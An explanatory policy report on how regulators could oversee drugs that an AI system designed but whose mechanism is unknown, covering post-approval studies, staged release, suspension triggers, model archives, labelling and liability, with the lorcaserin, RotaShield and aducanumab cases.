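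Doctors also learn what to watch for from similar drugs. In its 2005 *Guidance for Industry* on monitoring drugs after approval, FDA notes that harms caused by some products can raise safety concerns about others in the same pharmacological class. An unexplained drug has no known class, although chemists can still compare its structure to other molecules. Monitoring for every symptom is a poor substitute because comparing hundreds of them would produce many false alarms.

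A drug that an AI system has optimised for certain measurements could do worse on things nobody measured. Suppose a system ranks 10,000 molecules by how much they lower blood sugar in short animal tests. One hundred of them do so partly by disrupting how cells produce energy, which slowly damages the heart. If this disruption lowers blood sugar enough to put 50 of the 100 among the top 200, the share of dangerous molecules rises from 1% in the full list to 25% in the shortlist. The heart damage takes longer to appear than the tests last, so the ranking would not reveal it.

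This is an inference from how selection works, and nobody has shown that AI-designed drugs cause more hidden harm than others. Selection does not make an unmeasured harm more common if that harm is unrelated to what the system rewards. A system that also screens out known toxic effects could produce safer drugs overall. Human chemists have a similar problem. The changes they make to help a molecule bind tightly often make it larger and greasier, and such molecules are more likely to act on other proteins too. But an AI system can search far more molecules, which gives it more chances to find one that does well only on the tests.

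### What regulators can require after approval

Since 2007, American law has let FDA order a company to study a drug's safety after approval. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists three purposes for these studies: assessing a known serious risk, investigating signs of one, and identifying an unexpected one. The third matters most for an unexplained drug, but the statute allows it only when available data indicate the potential for a serious risk. A company could argue that not knowing how its drug works doesn't count as such data. Before ordering a study, FDA must also decide that routine reports and its own monitoring databases would not be enough.

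A study required after approval can reveal a harm that nobody predicted. When FDA approved the weight-loss drug lorcaserin in 2012, it required a large trial of the drug's effects on the heart. The trial enrolled about 12,000 people and did not find the feared heart problems, but 7.7% of those on lorcaserin developed cancer, compared with 7.1% on placebo. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but FDA judged that the possible risk outweighed the drug's modest benefit. The manufacturer withdrew lorcaserin in 2020 at the agency's request.

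FDA can also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, which may restrict who can prescribe or receive a drug. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so pharmacies may dispense it only through a programme that includes pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant. The strictest REMS measures must address a specific serious risk listed on the label. An unexplained drug may have no such known risk, so a REMS is a poor tool for harms that nobody has identified.

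Monitoring patients also helps only if doctors can act before the damage is permanent. Graham and colleagues examined cases of patients who took troglitazone and found that 19 went from normal liver function to irreversible injury within a month. The researchers therefore doubted that monthly blood tests could prevent liver failure.

In the European Union, a conditional authorisation lets a company sell a drug for an unmet medical need before its evidence is complete, if the likely benefits of earlier access outweigh the risks. It must be renewed each year, and the company must finish the remaining studies. EMA can also recommend a post-authorisation safety study, either as a condition of approval or later if a concern arises. Every new drug needs a risk management plan that covers known risks, potential risks and missing information. For an unexplained drug, the company could list the effects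 of combining it with other medicines as missing information and propose a study of them. European leaflets for drugs with a new active ingredient also carry a black triangle for about five years to prompt patients and doctors to report side effects.

Reports from doctors and patients work well for detecting harms that are distinctive and follow soon after treatment. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that trials of several vaccines of this kind had included five cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 given a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. After doctors reported cases to the government's monitoring system, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine and began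 two investigations. The investigations showed that the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times higher than expected in the two weeks after the first dose, which amounted to one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

A drug that raised the yearly risk of a heart attack from 10 to 13 in 1,000 would harm many people, but a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see only one extra case in about seven years and would have no reason to blame the drug. To detect such harm, researchers need a registry that follows everyone who takes the drug and similar people who do not, though it cannot fully replace a randomised comparison.

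### How often companies finish the required studies

On 30 September 2024, companies had 1,636 open studies that FDA had required. The table shows how many of these were behind their original schedule or had ended early without a final report.

| Purpose of the study | Open studies | Off schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety after approval | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Use in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Confirming an accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
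| Drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 |
| All | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |

These figures make compliance look better than it is, because many of the studies counted as on schedule were not yet due to start. Older studies give a clearer picture. Of the 316 that FDA required in the 2018 fiscal year, companies had completed 112 to its satisfaction by September 2024 (35%), and 75 were late (24%). FDA had released companies from another 64, for instance because a study was no longer feasible or the drug had left the market. The remaining 65 were on schedule or awaiting FDA's review. Delays to children's studies are especially worrying for an unexplained drug, because its effects in children are hard to predict.

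In *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) examined the 100 trials that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021. They found that 54 were late. Outside cancer, 15 of 16 trials missed their deadlines. Half of the late trials were still incomplete or had ended with the company withdrawing the drug's approved use. They also found that manufacturers faced few consequences for delay.

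### The case of aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody for Alzheimer's disease that clears clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail, then argued from a later analysis that one of them had shown a benefit. Almost all of FDA's outside advisers found the evidence inadequate. In June 2021 FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. The approval depended on a further study, which was never finished.

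Herder (2023) notes in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that the drug initially cost $56,000 a year and that the trial to confirm its benefit was not due to finish until 2030. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial (Biogen, 2024). The company said that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness, and that it had considered the time and money the trial would take and how far the field was likely to have advanced by the time the drug could win full approval. *Adieu to Aduhelm*, an article on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, quotes a scientist who said that few people had enrolled. Because the trial ended early, patients who had taken aducanumab never learned whether it had slowed their disease.

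Scientists could see the amyloid disappear on brain scans, so the difficulty did not come from a missing mechanism. But a company selling an unexplained drug would have the same commercial reasons to delay or abandon a study, and without that study the public would have even less evidence about the drug. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general, examined 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three, including aducanumab. FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two are no longer on the market, and the confirmatory trial for the other was late.

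Under a change Congress made to the law in December 2022, FDA must set the conditions for any required confirmatory study by the date of approval, and it can insist that the study is under way before then. Companies must report on the study's progress every six months. Herder considers this an improvement but doubts that it goes far enough, because FDA keeps wide discretion and is reluctant to withdraw approvals. One official told Herder it was "Armageddon" when FDA revoked its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer and patients and the manufacturer fought the decision in a public hearing.

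Herder proposes that an outside body, independent of both FDA and industry, design the confirmatory studies and decide which drugs have shown enough benefit to stay on sale. Herder also proposes pausing FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug until the company has agreed on a study design. Both ideas would suit a drug whose rationale only an AI system understands, though the outside body would need money, staff and legal authority it now lacks.

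### Larger, longer and repeated trials

Neither the FDA nor the EMA sets special conditions for unexplained treatments, so most ideas for extra safeguards are inferred from existing rules. The simplest is a larger trial. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 5,000, a company would have to give the drug to 15,000 people, or enroll 30,000 in total with an equal placebo group. If a trial of 1,000 people costs what Prasad and Makary estimate for a pivotal trial, one with 30,000 would cost between $0.9 billion and $4.5 billion. A simpler trial that recorded mainly deaths and hospital admissions, as RECOVERY did, would cost much less.

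A trial of this size has been done before. After RotaShield was withdrawn, the maker of RotaTeq, another rotavirus vaccine, tested it in a much larger trial. *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007) reports that the trial included 71,725 infants and found no statistically significant increase in bowel obstruction within 42 days. Later monitoring of RotaTeq and a similar vaccine found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, a risk too small for even that trial to detect reliably.

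FDA can already ask for a larger or longer trial, because it must refuse a drug if there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. FDA's June 2026 draft says that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may include too few people, or treat them too briefly, to show that it is safe. The ICH guideline lists several reasons to collect more safety data, including worrying results in animals, harms from related drugs, and a small or uncertain benefit. The list does not include the lack of a known mechanism, but the guideline says there may be other reasons.

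A longer trial would reveal different harms from a larger one. If a company kept 3,000 patients in their original groups for two more years, investigators might see a slow rise in heart disease that they would miss in a six-month trial of 30,000 patients. But extending the trial would be unethical if the drug saved lives and the control group had to go without it.

An independent team could also repeat the main trial, which could catch mistakes in how the company recruited patients or recorded outcomes. Herder's outside body is the closest published proposal, although it would study drugs after approval. Repeating the trial would mean paying for another one and probably waiting several more years. FDA can ask for a second trial, but the statute requires investigators to be qualified, not independent, so making independence compulsory would probably take a new law. A cheaper alternative would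 be to let independent statisticians reanalyse the original patient data, as FDA's own reviewers often do.

### Staged release and triggers for suspension

Regulators could limit a new drug to a small group at first and widen access as evidence accumulates. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler of EMA and colleagues proposed such a system, called adaptive licensing, for drugs in general. EMA tested a similar approach in a pilot project between 2014 and 2016.

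Staged release is most useful when a drug treats a mild condition. Suppose an unexplained eczema pill causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 1,000 within a year. If a million people took it at once, about 1,000 would die. If 10,000 took it in the first year, about ten would die, and those deaths would almost certainly expose the problem before anyone else took the pill.

The case for limiting a drug's early release is much weaker when the drug saves lives. If a heart failure pill cut yearly deaths from 9% to 6% and a million people could benefit, limiting it to 10,000 of them for a year would lead to almost 30,000 more deaths than giving it to everyone. A side effect that killed one patient in 1,000 would kill about 1,000 of the remaining people if they took the pill too, and the 6% measured in the trials would already include deaths from any side effect that acted quickly. Regulators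 would do better to release the pill widely and follow as many patients as possible.

American law gives the FDA limited power to release a drug in stages. The agency can restrict distribution under accelerated approval, or through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) if the drug has a specific serious risk. Otherwise it can approve the drug for a narrow group of patients, but doctors may legally prescribe it to others. EU law lets the Commission attach conditions to an authorisation, and national health systems can limit which patients they will pay to treat with the drug.

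Monitoring committees in trials use preset thresholds, which suggests that a regulator could also agree in advance on results that would suspend sales. Suppose 10,000 people in a registry take a drug for a year, and unexplained liver failure normally affects one person in a million a year. Two cases would be enough for an alarm, because if the drug had no effect, the chance of seeing two or more would be about one in 20,000. A threshold for heart attacks would work less well. If 100 were expected, the regulator might set the threshold at 130 to avoid false alarms, but a drug that raised the risk by 20% would reach it only about one time in five.

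Too many triggers would cause false alarms. If 200 unrelated triggers each had a one in 1,000 chance of going off by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 18%. A false alarm could take a useful drug away from patients who depend on it, so a trigger might at first stop only new prescriptions while investigators checked the cases.

Under American law, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard, but FDA normally has to offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval. Herder notes that the proposed Accelerated Approval Integrity Act would have automatically ended an accelerated approval after five years if nobody had confirmed the drug's benefit, but Congress left this provision out of the 2022 reforms. A binding automatic trigger would therefore probably need legislation, although a company could voluntarily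 agree to stop selling a drug if it crossed a threshold. European authorities can suspend a drug quickly to protect public health. For software that adjusts treatment, a company could include similar limits in a predetermined change control plan.

### An archive of the model and tests by outsiders

If an AI system designed the drug, the developer could keep a copy of the exact version used, along with its training data, settings and records of how it chose the molecule. No regulator clearly requires this for AI systems used in drug discovery. It would extend the EMA's expectation that companies document high-impact models used in trials.

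An archive could help investigators respond to the first injuries, though it would not prevent them. If the drug turned out to damage the liver, they could search the training data for a warning and find other molecules the system had rated highly for similar reasons. They could also identify other drugs in development that came from the same version of the system. Drugs from one system might share its mistakes, so harm from one would be a reason to look more closely at the others.

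Storing the model would be cheap. A model with a trillion parameters would take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, although the training data might need far more space. Keeping the software usable for decades would be harder, particularly if the company had rented a model that its supplier later retired. Training data may include patients' records or trade secrets, so an independent archive might hold a sealed copy and open it only after a serious injury. American rules require sponsors to keep trial records for two years after approval. That would have been too short for lorcaserin, whose possible cancer risk emerged more than seven years after approval.

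Regulators could also ask outside laboratories to test the molecule before approval. This is another inference from existing practice, since companies already test drugs against panels of proteins known to cause harm when a drug acts on them. An independent laboratory could use a wider panel, or try to find the drug's target by methods the company had not used. The tests would cost far less than a large trial, but would catch only known hazards, such as activation of the 5-HT2B receptor. Outside experts could use another AI system to suggest further tests, though it might miss the same hazards as the first.

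The FDA can already ask for more laboratory work and consult outside advisers, but it must protect companies' trade secrets. If a company published a drug's structure and offered free samples before approval, independent scientists could start studying the drug years earlier. A regulator could encourage this without a new law.

### What patients should be told

American consent rules require researchers to describe a trial's reasonably foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, to warn participants that the treatment may have unforeseeable ones. Researchers should also tell participants about new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. For an unexplained drug, a specific statement would be more useful than a general warning. The consent form could say that an AI system proposed the drug, that scientists do not know how it works, and that they therefore cannot predict which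 organs it might affect.

After approval, the label could explain the limits of the evidence in numbers:

> About 1,500 people took this medicine in trials. Scientists do not know how it works. A serious side effect that affects fewer than one person in 500 may not have appeared.

Existing rules already require the label to state when a mechanism is unknown and to describe the safety data. Judging from those rules, FDA could probably also accept a plain statement of what the trials could have missed, as long as it was accurate and not misleading. Adding it would cost almost nothing and might encourage patients to report unusual symptoms. The main risk is that it would frighten people away from a drug that would help them, so a label for the heart failure pill should give the reduction in deaths equal prominence.

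Consent cannot make up for weak evidence. A person with a fatal illness may agree to almost anything, and few patients can judge whether a trial was large enough. Most people also don't sign a detailed consent form when a doctor prescribes an approved drug. Doctors must generally tell patients about important risks, but some American states require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require what a reasonable doctor would say.

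### Whether regulators have the capacity

These safeguards would require regulators to follow a drug for years, and recent turnover at FDA makes that harder. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner in July 2026, after Makary left. *This Week at FDA*, a news roundup from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that health secretary Robert Kennedy has since announced that Diamantas will leave and Sara Brenner will return as acting commissioner. Brenner would be the agency's third leader since the start of 2026. The confirmatory trial for aducanumab was supposed to last longer than several commissioners' terms, so the conditions for an unexplained drug should be in writing, with dates and a named office to enforce them.

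The agency's incentives are also a problem. Companies pay fees that fund much of FDA's drug review, and in return FDA commits to reviewing most applications by set deadlines. An official told Herder that staff are likely to prioritize a promising new drug over the study plan for a drug already on sale. The current fee law expires at the end of September 2027. In renewing it, Congress could tie some of the money to completing safety studies on time, or adopt Herder's proposal to pause the review deadline.

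FDA could use AI to do some of this work. Bilodeau cites a Bipartisan Policy Center study that found FDA's reported uses of AI rose 148% between 2024 and 2025. The agency receives about two million reports of side effects a year, and software could sort them and find similar cases much faster than people. But a model that learned from familiar side effects might rank an unfamiliar one as unimportant, which would be especially dangerous for an unexplained drug. FDA could have people read a random 1% of the reports, or about 20,000 a year, to measure what the software missed. If staff no longer have the time or expertise to do this, AI would speed up FDA's monitoring, but no one would know whether it was reliable.

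### Who is liable for an unexplained harm

If a drug injures someone, the company that sold it is usually the main defendant, whether a chemist or an AI system designed the molecule. In most American states, the company is liable if it failed to warn of a risk that it knew or should have known about. The Supreme Court decided in *Wyeth v. Levine* in 2009 that FDA approval of the label does not generally prevent such a claim. But if nobody could have known about the risk, the patient may lose. A doctor who prescribed the drug according to its label would probably have met the usual standard of care, and FDA is largely immune from lawsuits over drug approvals.

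An AI system makes it harder to decide what the company should have known. Suppose the system would have predicted liver damage if asked, but the company never asked. A court might find that a careful company would have. An archived copy of the model would let both sides check what it would have predicted, which is a reason for patients to want an archive and for some companies to resist one.

Patients also have to show that the drug caused their injury. They do not always need to explain how, but a known mechanism makes the claim more convincing. Without one, they must rely heavily on statistics. If a drug multiplies the risk of an illness by R, the share of cases among its users that it caused is roughly

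(R − 1) ÷ R

RotaShield multiplied the risk of bowel obstruction by at least 20 in the two weeks after the first dose, so it caused about 95% of the cases in that period. A drug that raised the risk of a heart attack by 30% would cause only 23% of the heart attacks among its users. Courts usually ask whether the drug more likely than not caused the injury, so even if the drug harmed thousands of patients, none of them could win on that 23% figure alone.

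European law will soon be somewhat more favourable to patients. A new Product Liability Directive covers drugs and software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective or caused the injury if the patient shows that this is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can still generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which may be easy for an unexplained drug.

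A compensation fund could pay injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. Congress created one for vaccines in 1986, funded by a tax on each dose. Covering unexplained drugs would require a new law, and a levy would raise their price. The fund would also have to decide which injuries to cover. The vaccine programme uses a table of recognised injuries and presumes, for example, that a rotavirus vaccine caused a bowel obstruction that began within three weeks. Nobody could write such a table for an unexplained drug before it had injured people, so the fund would need to accept statistical evidence from registries. It might also need to pay part of a claim when the drug had probably caused only some of the cases.
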